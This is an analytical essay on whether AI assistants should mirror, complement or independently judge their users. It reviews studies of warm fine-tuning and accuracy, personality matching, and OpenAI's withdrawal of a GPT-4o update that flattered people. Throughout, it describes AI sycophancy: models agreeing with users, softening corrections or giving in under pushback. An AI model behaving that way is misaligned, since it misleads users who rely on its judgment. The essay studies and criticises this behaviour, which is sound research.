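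The assistant that says 160 shows why that condition matters. Its answer produces the largest spread in the table and also the worst result, twice as far from the truth as the user's own estimate. More disagreement does not always reduce the error, even though the formula subtracts the spread from the mean squared error, because moving an estimate further from the truth also raises the mean squared error. In this case, that increase is much larger than the extra spread subtracted.

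In this example, averaging improves on the user's answer of 120 whenever the assistant's answer is between 40 and 120. An assistant that errs on the same side as the user has to be closer to the truth than the user is, but one that errs on the other side can be up to three times as far away as the user and still help. An assistant that answered 45 would be much less accurate than the user, yet the average would be 82.5, which is slightly closer to the truth than 120.

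The distance between an assistant's answer and the user's doesn't determine whether averaging them helps. Suppose the true value is 100 and the user guesses 120. An assistant that says 80 and one that says 160 both differ from the user by 40, but averaging with the first gives 100 and averaging with the second gives 140. If an assistant knows nothing about the subject and tosses a coin to decide whether to go 40 higher or 40 lower, the average is correct half the time and has a squared error of 1,600 the other half. The mean squared error is 800, twice the 400 that the user would have had without asking. An assistant therefore needs some information about the truth for its disagreement to be useful.

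Users can choose a partner whose errors tend not to follow their own across questions, but they can't choose one whose error will offset theirs on a particular question, because they don't know the true value when they ask. Suppose a user and an assistant are each typically wrong by 20, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their answers is typically wrong by about 14. If their errors have a correlation of .8, the average is typically wrong by about 19, which is only slightly better than either answer alone.

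Blind spots are worse than random errors because they push every estimate in the same direction. The founder's plan counts $10 of income from each subscriber but leaves out $11 of running costs. If the assistant also leaves out the costs, both will expect to make $10 per subscriber. Adding more assistants with the same blind spot won't help, because the average of their answers will still be $11 too high.

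The founder's case also shows a limit of averaging. Suppose the assistant correctly calculates that each subscriber loses the company $1. Averaging this with the founder's estimate of a $10 profit gives a profit of $4.50, which is closer to the truth but still makes the launch look like a good idea. At 5,000 subscribers, the founder would expect to make $22,500 a month but would lose $5,000. When one partner has left something out, the two should not average their estimates. The founder needs to use the assistant's figure instead, which requires recognising that it is the better one.

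## The case for adapting manner while keeping judgment independent

The founder expects to make $10 on each subscriber, but the assistant has calculated a loss of $1. The plan improves only if the assistant calculates correctly and the founder believes the result. Supporters of the third position rely on the assistant's judgment for the first and its manner for the second. They think it should judge the plan as it would for any other user, so that the founder's optimism doesn't affect the calculation. Its manner should suit this founder, who reads short, excited messages and skims everything else.

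Independent judgment is a weaker aim than complementary judgment. An assistant that overlooks running costs for every customer will overlook them for the founder too, even though its judgment is independent of the founder's. The third position protects people from having their mistakes repeated back to them, but not from mistakes they happen to share with the assistant.

### What the developers intend

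Anthropic considered having its model, Claude, mirror users' opinions and decided against it. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) discusses three ways for a model to deal with people who hold very different views. It could adopt the views of whoever it is talking to, which Anthropic calls "pandering and insincere". It could hold middling views, but those are still one particular set of views. It could claim to have no opinions, but training leaves models with leanings, so the claim would make Claude seem more objective than it is. Anthropic chose instead to train Claude to be honest about its leanings, even when the user disagrees, and curious about the user's views. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, told Big Technology that the aim is for Claude to be like a well-liked traveller who adjusts to local customs and to the person they are talking to "without pandering to them".

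Askell is also the main author of *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be tactfully honest, but they rule out even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. The constitution's guidance on code is close to the founder's case. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should point out any others it notices, though it need not fix them. By the same reasoning, an assistant should tighten the launch plan as asked and mention the missing costs. Claude may keep an opinion to itself, and on hot-button political topics it should do so by default. Withholding an opinion is different from claiming to have none, but it means users will not always hear Claude's independent judgment.

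OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the February 2025 version allows the assistant to "politely push back" when a request runs against the user's best interests. The Decoder also quotes that version as saying the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. Under the same version, the assistant should give the same facts however the user phrases an objective question, and it may sympathise with the user's view but should not adopt it just to agree. This is very nearly the third position. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also presents that version as a renewed commitment to customisation.

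Two months later, in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, to improve its personality. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy. Users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. The Model Spec already contained the rule about the sounding board, so a written policy of independent judgment does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

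In August 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose among preset personalities, initially Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Offering this choice makes sense only if every personality would give a founder the same figure for running costs.

### Does a change of tone change the answers?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether style and substance are as separate as developers assume. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Finally, they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, all of which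 had answers the researchers could check.

The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, the average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

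The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question, with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Question, with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question, with a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| Question, with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. But the warm models did worst where a friend might also be tempted to soften the truth. The pressure on a warm assistant to agree would be greatest if the founder wrote, after a bad week, that the plan was surely ready now.

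Further training can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks for this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

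In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also tended to increase errors, but by less and not in every case.

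The warm style involved more than manner, though. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) printed their rewriting instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper. They told GPT-4o to change "only the style" and keep every fact, but they also asked for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. Telling the founder not to worry is reassuring, but it also implies that there is little to worry about. A model that learns to reassure people may therefore also be learning to make favourable judgments.

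### A reply, and what it leaves standing

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the experiment had no version trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. The cold version can't serve as that control, because a cold tone may itself affect accuracy. Suppose that further training lowers a model's accuracy by five points, a cold tone raises it by five, and a warm tone lowers it by two. The cold model would be as accurate as before, and the warm model would be seven points worse. Warmth would seem to have caused the whole drop, though five of the seven points came from the training.

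They therefore built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. Three of their tests overlap with those of Ibrahim and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Model | Before training | Trained, tone unchanged | Trained, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
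| Misconceptions | Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Misconceptions | Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Misconceptions | DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| General knowledge | Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| General knowledge | Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| General knowledge | DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| Medicine | Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Medicine | Qwen | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| Medicine | DeepSeek | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy fell from 66 percent to 59 percent with the tone unchanged and to 60 percent with a warm tone. Warmth made no difference overall, and most of the drop came from training on conversations that weren't much like the test questions.

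This weakens the original finding but doesn't overturn it. Shi and colleagues used models about the size of Llama-8b, the one model whose broad knowledge suffered in the earlier experiment, so training may damage them more than it damages GPT-4o. Their questions on misconceptions and medicine were multiple-choice, which leaves a model little room to soften an answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked open questions. Both teams asked open questions on general knowledge. There, two of the three small models lost 4 points when trained to be warmer, close to the 4.9 that Ibrahim and colleagues found, while the third gained 9.

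Instructions provide another kind of evidence, because they involve no further training and so can't do this sort of damage. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its score on general knowledge fell from 73 to 62 percent. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because they marked answers by matching their wording, and a chattier reply could lose marks without being wrong. When they told the model to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its best score on that test.

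That last instruction is a version of the third position, and Shi and colleagues also tried training models to follow it. They assigned a tone to each kind of task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm for questions likely to elicit sycophantic agreement. On a test of sycophancy, Llama resisted the user's view in 3.7 percent of cases before this training and 9.6 percent after it. The model still sided with the user about nine times in ten, so getting the tone right will not produce independent judgment by itself.

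Neither team matched the assistant's tone to the individual user, which is what the third position proposes. If warmth is risky and directness is fairly safe, the risk of matching will depend on the user. An assistant could copy the founder's short sentences at little risk, but matching someone who writes at length about their sadness would move it towards the style in which Ibrahim and colleagues found the most errors. All of these models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which may be better at changing their tone without changing their content.

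### When the model knows who is asking

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) comes closer to the founder's situation because it gave models a description of the user. Kelley and Riedl invented 500 people with varying ages, jobs and Big Five traits. Nine models answered the same questions with and without a description, and another model judged the two replies against each other. If the description made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised reply half the time.

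On requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more validating in 66 percent of pairs and more hedged in 70 percent, but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27 percent. Knowing about the user made the models gentler and readier to question the user's assumptions, as supporters of the third position hope. On moral questions from people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models again became gentler but assigned blame much as they had without knowing about the user.

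In debates, however, when a user declared strong agreement or disagreement with the model's argument, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70 percent of pairs. In a further test, one model argued for ten rounds. Describing the user to the model did not significantly increase how often it gave up its position, but rebuttals based on the user's supposed personal experience did. The founder might get frank advice when first asking about the plan, but the model might give in once the founder argues back with stories from earlier companies.

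The users in this study were simulated. Kelley and Riedl warn that real people may mistake that much validation and hedging for agreement, even when a careful reader would not. That would be a serious problem for the third position, because an assistant could keep its judgment independent but state it so gently that the founder came away thinking the plan was fine.

Some kinds of manner also can't be separated from judgment, even in principle. The founder likes short replies, and a short reply has to leave things out. If there is room for three points, the assistant must decide whether the running costs are one of them, and a rule about style can't settle that. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a gradual version of this, in which a model first learns how a researcher likes answers presented and later starts choosing evidence and counterarguments to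 suit the researcher. An assistant that remembers which warnings the founder ignored could start to treat "no warnings" as another formatting preference.

### Who decides what counts as a blind spot

Even an assistant with independent judgment has to decide whether to volunteer it. The founder asked only for a tighter plan. Perhaps the founder knows about the $11 and intends to lose a dollar a month on each subscriber for a year, expecting computing to get cheaper. The missing line would then be deliberate, and an assistant usually can't tell whether it is. It is also the founder's company and money. An assistant that corrects millions of people according to one developer's idea of a sound plan has a lot of influence that nobody asked it to have.

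Askell and Carlsmith give this argument considerable weight. They want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to carry out a reasonable request even after voicing a concern about it. They also want it to avoid lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, adding needless caveats, and being condescending about people's ability to make informed decisions.

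But people who want to make their own decisions also want not to be misled, and the two wishes rarely conflict. A founder who hasn't chosen to sell at a loss needs a sentence about costs to make that choice, and one who has can dismiss it in a few seconds. An assistant that respects the founder's autonomy should still mention the costs, but it shouldn't cut the launch in half without asking or bring them up in every later conversation.

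Askell and Carlsmith accept a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. The same test could apply to corrections. The founder, once aware of the running costs, would almost certainly have wanted to hear about them. It is much less clear whether the founder would have wanted to hear that growth at all costs is a shallow goal, and an assistant could only guess. The test works best where the person's aims are obvious and only a fact is missing.

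### Letting the user set the level of challenge

Instead of guessing what users want, developers could ask them. Tech Policy Press' *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable* proposes tools that let users decide how much their assistant challenges what they know and believe. This respects autonomy better than any default, and it lets people choose a tough critic at work and a gentle one at home.

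Its weakness is that people's blind spots would affect which setting they choose. The founder sees no need to be challenged on costs, so would have no reason to turn the setting up, and the people who most need correcting may well choose the least of it. Choosing in advance would help a little. Someone who asks a friend to be tough on next week's speech does so while calm, before they get defensive about it, and the founder might likewise agree today to have every future budget checked.

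The setting also needs limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that users should be able to tailor a model to themselves within limits set by the developer, which must in turn fall within limits set by governments. The paper lists usefulness and autonomy among the benefits of personalisation, and dependence and a narrower range of views among the risks. A scheme like this could let the founder choose how bluntly an assistant disagrees and how often it questions their strategy, but not whether it considers the strategy's downsides.

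### Facts and tastes

On matters of taste, a good answer depends on who is asking, as Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2011) point out in their study of how people use advice on such matters. No film is equally enjoyable to everyone, whereas the running cost is $11 whoever asks. So the third position can't mean reaching the same conclusions for everyone on matters of taste, though it is sometimes put that way.

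On matters of taste, an assistant does better to mirror the user's preferences, and doing so isn't sycophancy. Suppose a user would rate a certain comedy 8 out of 10. A friend with the same sense of humour gives it 8, and a well-informed critic with a different one gives it 4. The friend's rating is right for this user, and averaging it with the critic's gives 6, which is worse. Errors can offset each other only when both advisers are estimating the same true value, and the critic's 4 is accurate for someone with a different sense of humour.

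The name of the founder's app and the look of its website are largely matters of taste, but most real requests mix preferences with factual claims. A founder who plans to "grow first and worry about profit later" is expressing a preference for risk, which is the founder's to have, and also predicting that the company will survive long enough to make a profit. An assistant can accept the preference and still check the prediction, which is true or false whatever the founder prefers. Stated more carefully, the third position is that an assistant's recommendations should depend on what the user wants, but its claims about the world should not depend on who is asking.

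### How the position could fail

Adapting an assistant's manner could turn into mirroring if it keeps changing the assistant's judgment too. Researchers could test this by having many users with different styles, moods and opinions ask the same factual questions, and counting how often the substance of the answer changes. They would need to test long conversations as well as single replies, since MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research in which the problem often grew as conversations went on. They would also need to compare any model they trained to adapt its tone with one trained on the same material with the tone unchanged, for the reason Shi and colleagues give.

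A model that never changed its answer would pass that test and still be a bad adviser. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model to resist users can also make it resist good reasons. Suppose the founder replies that the app store has cut its fee from $3 to $1. That lowers the running cost to $9, so each subscriber earns the company $1, and the assistant should say so. It should not change its answer just because the founder repeats the old figure more confidently. A fair test would include both kinds of reply and check that the assistant changes its answer only in response to the first.

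Commercial pressure could produce the same failure even if the technical problem has a solution. Eder and colleagues found that people preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and the GPT-4o update shows how training on users' approval can push a model toward agreeing with them, against its developer's stated policy. If assistants with independent judgment lose users to more agreeable ones, developers will be tempted to make their own assistants less independent.

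The position could also turn out to be little different from complementing the user politely. Its distinctive claim is that matching the founder's manner makes the founder more likely to accept an unwelcome figure. Researchers could test this by giving people the same correction in either their own style or a neutral one and recording how many fix the plan. If the numbers are equal, matching may be pleasant, but the benefit comes entirely from the independent judgment. If fewer people fix the plan after hearing the correction in their own style, perhaps because it sounds too much like agreement, developers would do better not to adapt the assistant's manner.

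## Do people prefer machines that resemble them?

Matching a user's manner can make a correction easier to accept only if people respond well to machines that match them. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, first with text on a screen, then with robots, and now with chatbots, which can take on almost any personality given a few lines of instructions. Studies of matching personalities have had conflicting results. The evidence on matching opinions is clearer, though there is less of it, and it shows that people trust a chatbot more when it takes their side.

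### From a text screen to a robot dog

*Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the first experiments on this question. The researchers used a questionnaire to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then asked each person to work with a computer on the desert survival problem, in which people imagine being stranded in a desert and rank objects by how much they would help. Half of each group got a dominant computer, which made assertions, gave orders, expressed a lot of confidence and always went first. The other half got a submissive computer, which asked questions, made suggestions, expressed little confidence and always went second. The researchers had written all the computers' lines in advance, and both versions contained the same information.

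People whose computer matched their own type rated it as friendlier and more competent, found the session more satisfying, and were happier with their own performance. The gap in competence ratings was about one standard deviation, which is large given that the advice was identical. Neither computer got better ratings overall, so the result can't come from everyone liking the same style, an explanation that several later studies can't rule out.

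Two later experiments found the reverse. In 2000, Katherine Isbister and Clifford Nass tested an on-screen character whose words and body language were extroverted or introverted. Rahman and Desai report that people wanted the character's cues to be consistent, but unexpectedly tended to favour a personality that complemented their own. In 2006, Kwan Min Lee and colleagues had 48 people play with Sony's robot dog, AIBO, which behaved like an extrovert for some and an introvert for others. People enjoyed the dog more, and thought it more intelligent, when its personality was the opposite of theirs.

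Christopher Dryer co-authored the 1995 study, and in 1997 he and Leonard Horowitz published the experiments in which people were happier with a human partner who was their opposite in dominance. Together, the two papers suggest that a dominant person wants a dominant computer but a submissive human partner.

Both findings could be true. When two dominant people work together, they may fight over who decides. The computer in 1995 sounded bossy but had no power over the user, so a dominant user could enjoy its confidence without giving up any control. If this explains the difference, the best personality for an assistant depends on how much it can do by itself. The founder might like an adviser that says "move the launch forward" but be furious with one that moves it without asking. This explanation is a guess, because neither study varied how much control the partner had.

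Michiel Joosse and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2013, based on the robot's task. People expect different personalities in different jobs, and these expectations may matter more than resemblance. Someone might want a lively robot as a museum guide and a quiet one as a cleaner, whatever their own personality.

### Thirteen studies of robots

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 studies of robots, with 980 participants in total. The average correlation between matching the robot's personality and accepting the robot was .24, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .14 to .43. (The paper's text labels this a squared correlation, but one of its other intervals goes below zero, which is impossible for a square.) Matching therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in acceptance. The correlation is close to the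 .21 between actual similarity and liking among people who have met briefly.

The studies disagree a great deal. The researchers estimate that about 71 percent of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tested whether age explained these differences and found a significant effect of matching among people aged 45 to 64 but not among younger adults. But the average effect was .24 for the older group and .13 for the younger, and the interval for younger adults ran from −.22 to .52, so the two groups may not really differ.

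Esterwood and colleagues also use "acceptance" broadly, to cover liking, trust, enjoyment and even the number of puzzles solved. Two of the studies they reviewed measured whether people saw the robot's personality as similar to their own, which is closer to checking that the matching worked than to measuring whether anyone wanted the robot. Most of the studies looked only at extroversion, and none recorded whether people kept using the robot.

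### A chatbot that copies its user

A chatbot can copy a whole personality instead of a single trait. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with about 100 people each. Participants chatted by text with two versions of an OpenAI model, named Pat and Alex, and knew both were software. They then rated each version from −2 to +2 on six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that they understood me". The average of the six ratings was the measure of closeness.

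In the first experiment, one version of the chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. The more anxious participants were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a correlation of .30), but their anxiety had no clear link with how close they felt to the calm one. On average, though, people felt closer to the calm version (0.61) than to the anxious one (−0.20). The experiment therefore shows that anxious people minded the anxious chatbot less than others did, but not that they would rather talk to it than to the calm one.

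The second experiment compared an extroverted version with an introverted one. Extroverts felt closer to the extroverted version than introverts did, with a correlation of .28. For the introverted version the correlation was .02, so introverts felt no closer to it than extroverts did.

In the preregistered third experiment, participants filled in a Big Five questionnaire before the chats, and the researchers scored each trait from −2 to +2. One chatbot copied the participant's profile, while the other had the same profile with every sign reversed. Someone who scored 2 on openness and −1 on agreeableness would talk to one chatbot with those scores and another with −2 and 1. Sixty-four percent of participants felt closer to the copy. The average difference was 0.57 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, and it was larger for people whose profile was further from its inverse.

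This is some of the most direct evidence that people feel closer to a chatbot with their own personality. But that chatbot was also much more pleasant than the one with the inverse personality. It wrote more positive messages, by a full standard deviation, and fewer negative ones.

This happens because most people describe themselves in flattering terms. The 150 Americans who planned a trip with a chatbot in Rahman and Desai's study gave themselves average scores of 4.02 for agreeableness, 3.73 for conscientiousness and 3.48 for emotional stability, on scales from 1 to 5. Reversing those scores around the midpoint of 3 gives 1.98, 2.27 and 2.52. The inverse of this average person is unfriendly, careless and rather anxious. Many people would prefer the copy, even if they don't resemble it. Humberg and colleagues found a similar problem in research on speed-dating, where unattractive partners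 are both less popular and less like the people rating them.

A little algebra shows how to separate the two explanations. Suppose that liking for a chatbot rises by *b* points for each point of agreeableness it has, and falls by *c* points for each point of difference between it and the user. A user with an agreeableness score of *m* gets a copy at *m* and an inverse at −*m*, which are 2|*m*| apart. The user will like the copy more than the inverse by:

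2*bm* + 2*c*|*m*|

For an agreeable user with a score of 1, the difference in liking between the copy and the inverse is 2*b* + 2*c*. If such users like the copy more by 0.8 points, it could be because everyone likes agreeable chatbots (*b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0) or because everyone likes similar ones (*b* = 0 and *c* = 0.4). Testing disagreeable users with a score of −1 would distinguish these explanations, because they would like the inverse more by 0.8 points under the first and the copy more by 0.8 points under the second.

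Castiello and colleagues found that more agreeable people preferred the copy more strongly, as did more extroverted people in one of two analyses. The result for agreeableness doesn't show whether people prefer chatbots that resemble them or simply like agreeable chatbots, because both explanations predict it if almost everyone scores above the midpoint. Extroversion could be more informative, because introverts are common. If similar numbers of introverts and extroverts took part, resemblance alone would make them prefer their copies about equally, so the stronger preference among extroverts suggests that people simply like outgoing chatbots.

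Another difficulty is that the questionnaire measured closeness partly by asking about similarity. Two of its six statements were "I felt that we are similar" and "I felt that they were different from me". A participant who noticed that the copy was more like them but liked both chatbots equally would still have given the copy a higher closeness score. However, answers to the six statements were closely correlated, and the total score correlated at .89 with an established measure of connection in conversation. People who felt similar to a chatbot mostly enjoyed talking to it as well.

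Participants also wrote more positive messages to the copy and fewer negative ones, and the researchers suggest that this reflects their preference. But participants could equally have been matching the chatbot's tone. In the first experiment, people wrote more positively to the calm chatbot regardless of how anxious they were.

### Opinion against personality

Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people each debate with GPT-5. They set the assistant's opinion and its extroversion independently, so the effects of the two can be compared directly. Each conversation lasted three to five minutes and dealt with one of five questions, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment.

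Participants rated an assistant more highly when it took their side. On a five-point scale, people who moderately favoured the proposition trusted an assistant that argued for it about half a point more than one that argued against it, while opponents placed more trust in the assistant that argued against it. Participants also rated the agreeing assistant as more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. The effect is reliable but modest. The participant's opinion and the assistant's side together explain about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

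A shared personality brought no such benefit. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted assistant similarly. Introverts found the introverted assistant less competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying than extroverts did, the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going without the assistant's help. Participants exchanged fewer messages with the introverted assistant, about 5.7 on average compared with 6.3. But the number did not depend on whether the two personalities matched, so it doesn't support the idea that introverts had particular trouble.

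Participants may have lost trust in an assistant that disagreed with them partly because it spent several minutes contradicting them, and not only because it held a different opinion. In a sample conversation where the two sides agree, the assistant answers with "Exactly!", "Absolutely!" and "I'm with you!" In one where they disagree, it objects to nearly everything the participant says. An assistant that held a different opinion but mostly kept it to itself might lose less trust, though this experiment can't show how much less.

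Participants changed their minds more after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them, although they rated an agreeing one as more persuasive. This is the most surprising result and the easiest to read too much into. The next table shows the average opinion after the chat, calculated from the paper's regression equation, on a scale from −2 (firmly against) to +2 (firmly for).

| Opinion before the chat | After an assistant that argued for | After an assistant that argued against |
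|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.00 | +0.68 |
| −1 | −0.62 | −1.11 |

Disagreeing assistants moved people's opinions by 0.32 and 0.38 points, while agreeing ones moved them by zero and 0.11. The researchers assigned the assistant's side at random, so the differences across each row show that the conversations influenced opinions.

The comparison between agreeing and disagreeing assistants is much less secure. People who answer a questionnaire twice tend to give slightly milder answers the second time, because some of their extreme answers were flukes. This drift towards the middle looks like persuasion when the assistant disagrees, and it hides persuasion when the assistant agrees. If the drift was 0.15 points, then without it disagreeing assistants would have moved people by 0.17 and 0.23 points, and agreeing ones by 0.15 and 0.26. Both pairs average about 0.2, so the difference would disappear.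 A drift of that size is plausible for a questionnaire with only four items. Eder and colleagues had no group that answered twice without a chat in between, so the size of the drift is unknown.

Even so, the assistant that participants rated more persuasive shifted their views no more than the other did, and possibly less. So a developer who asked users which of two assistants was more convincing would mostly learn which one they already agreed with.

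### Travel plans and a talk about burnout

Two other recent studies give personality matching little support. Rahman and Desai built three versions of a trip-planning chatbot, which were low, medium or high on all five traits at once, with emotional stability replacing neuroticism. Participants rated a chatbot higher on all six measures when its profile was closer to their own, with correlations between .23 and .30.

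However, the medium version was both the best liked and the closest match for most people. Its median match score was .72, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with .54 for the high version and .30 for the low one. People may have liked it because it resembled them, or because the low version was cold and the high one was too much. Once the researchers controlled for version, a closer match significantly improved the prediction only for trust. It explained an extra 2.5 percent of the variation, with a p-value of .049, just under the usual limit of .05. Because the researchers tested several outcomes, one result that close to the limit could easily be chance. The medium version also wasn't more effective, despite being the best liked. Of its 50 users, 41 finished their plans within ten minutes, compared with 44 and 45 for the other versions.

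Voice might convey personality better than text. In an early experiment by Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee, extroverts preferred an extroverted synthetic voice, and the effect was weaker with text. Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) tested this again with more realistic voices in *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*. They cloned the voices of four people, a man and a woman who had scored very high on extroversion and a man and a woman who had scored very low. Then 146 students listened to a cloned voice read a five-minute passage about job burnout.

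The students' extroversion was not significantly related to how much they liked the voice. Among those who heard an introverted voice first, extroverts liked it more than introverts did (r = .28), but the researchers had not planned that analysis. The only clear difference was that students liked the extroverted woman's voice more than the introverted woman's, whatever their own personality. Because there was only one speaker of each kind, that may have more to do with those two women than with extroversion. Listeners also can't see how a speaker responds to them in a monologue, and this is a large part of an assistant's personality.

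### Why the results conflict

Extroversion is the only trait that three of these recent studies tested separately. The table shows how users' own extroversion related to their ratings.

| Study | Situation | Extroverted agent | Introverted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castiello and colleagues, second experiment | Friendly chat | Extroverts rated it higher | No link |
| Eder and colleagues | Debate | No link | Extroverts rated it higher |
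| Hackney and colleagues | Recorded talk | No link | Extroverts rated it higher |

None of the three rows shows introverts rating an introverted agent higher than extroverts did. If resemblance mattered for its own sake, introverts should have favored agents like themselves too. The first row matches what similarity-attraction predicts for extroverts, and the other two contradict it.

All three rows are about extroversion, so the choice of trait can't explain the disagreement. But it could explain why copying a whole profile seemed to work when copying extroversion did not. Rahman and Desai cite earlier work that is also mixed on this. In one study of an advice chatbot, matching mattered mainly for extroversion and had little effect for agreeableness or conscientiousness. In another study, matching a text-based health assistant to the user's whole Big Five profile brought no significant benefit.

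The assistant's role is a more plausible explanation. In their first two experiments, Castiello and colleagues instructed the model to chat like a friend and told participants that the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. People may judge a friend by resemblance but a debate opponent by the quality of the argument. A travel planner or a business adviser has yet another role. The founder might enjoy chatting with an assistant as impulsive as they are but not want it to check the accounts.

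The task also affects how much personality a chatbot can show. In the free chats, the extroverted chatbot used words like "adventure" and "climbing", while the introverted one used "quiet" and "reading". The extroverted chatbot therefore seemed to share an extrovert's interests as well as their energy. Shared interests are close to what Donn Byrne varied in his original experiments with the invented stranger. In a debate about taxes on the rich, a chatbot has no reason to mention climbing, so a match in extroversion is mostly a match in style. If so, the positive results on personality may come partly from shared interests, which would make them more consistent with the finding that shared opinions raise trust.

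The studies also measured different outcomes, including closeness, trust and enjoyment. These don't have to rise together, since someone can feel close to a chatbot without believing what it says. For a working assistant, one useful outcome is how much people are willing to reveal. Rahman and Desai mention a study in which users disclosed more personal information to an agent whose level of dominance matched their own. This is limited evidence that mirroring encourages openness, because it covers only one trait and one agent.

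None of this research covers long use. In the recent studies, people spent between a few minutes and about half an hour with the machine. Any effect of resemblance may fade with time, as it seems to between people. A mismatch that is refreshing at first may also become tiring after several months.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would still have each person talk to an assistant with their own profile, but the second assistant would have the profile of another participant, chosen at random, instead of the inverse. If 200 people took part and the researchers used every profile once in each way, the two groups of assistants would have the same set of personalities. The matching assistants could not be more agreeable on average, so any preference for them would come from resemblance.

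Some of the assistants should also share the participant's opinions and some should not, independently of their personality. Among those that disagree, some should argue at every turn and others should state their view once and then help with the task. This would show how much of the loss of trust comes from the different opinion and how much from the arguing. Every participant should do the same task, with the assistant acting as a friend for some and an adviser for others. A further group should answer the opinion questions twice without a conversation, to measure how much opinions drift without one.

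The researchers would have to ask about liking and trust separately from similarity. They would also have to record how much people disclose and whether they come back when they are free to choose another assistant. Detecting a preference of 0.2 of a standard deviation, about a third of the effect for whole profiles, takes roughly 200 people for each role. Comparing one role with another would take more people. Researchers who can recruit 1,000 people for a single chat could recruit enough, although keeping them for six months would be harder and more expensive.

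If people preferred their own copy to a stranger's in every role, the case for matching personality would be much stronger. If they preferred it only when the chatbot was a friend, developers of companions would have a reason to match personality, but developers of work assistants would not. If the preference disappeared, the 64 percent would most likely mean that people prefer a pleasant chatbot to an unpleasant one.

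## Do similar or different partners produce better work?

People may prefer one chatbot and do better work with another. Researchers have studied how similarity affects work longest in human teams, where whether teammates are alike seems to matter little on average, but more for some traits and tasks. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral found larger effects in the main experiment with AI partners, published in 2026, but neither similarity nor difference explains those effects well.

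### What teams gain and lose from differences

The founder's business partner could differ from them in background, such as age or nationality, in personality, or in knowledge relevant to the plan. These differences don't always go together. A partner thirty years older who once built the same kind of company might also leave out the running costs, while an accountant of the founder's own age and temperament would probably notice they were missing.

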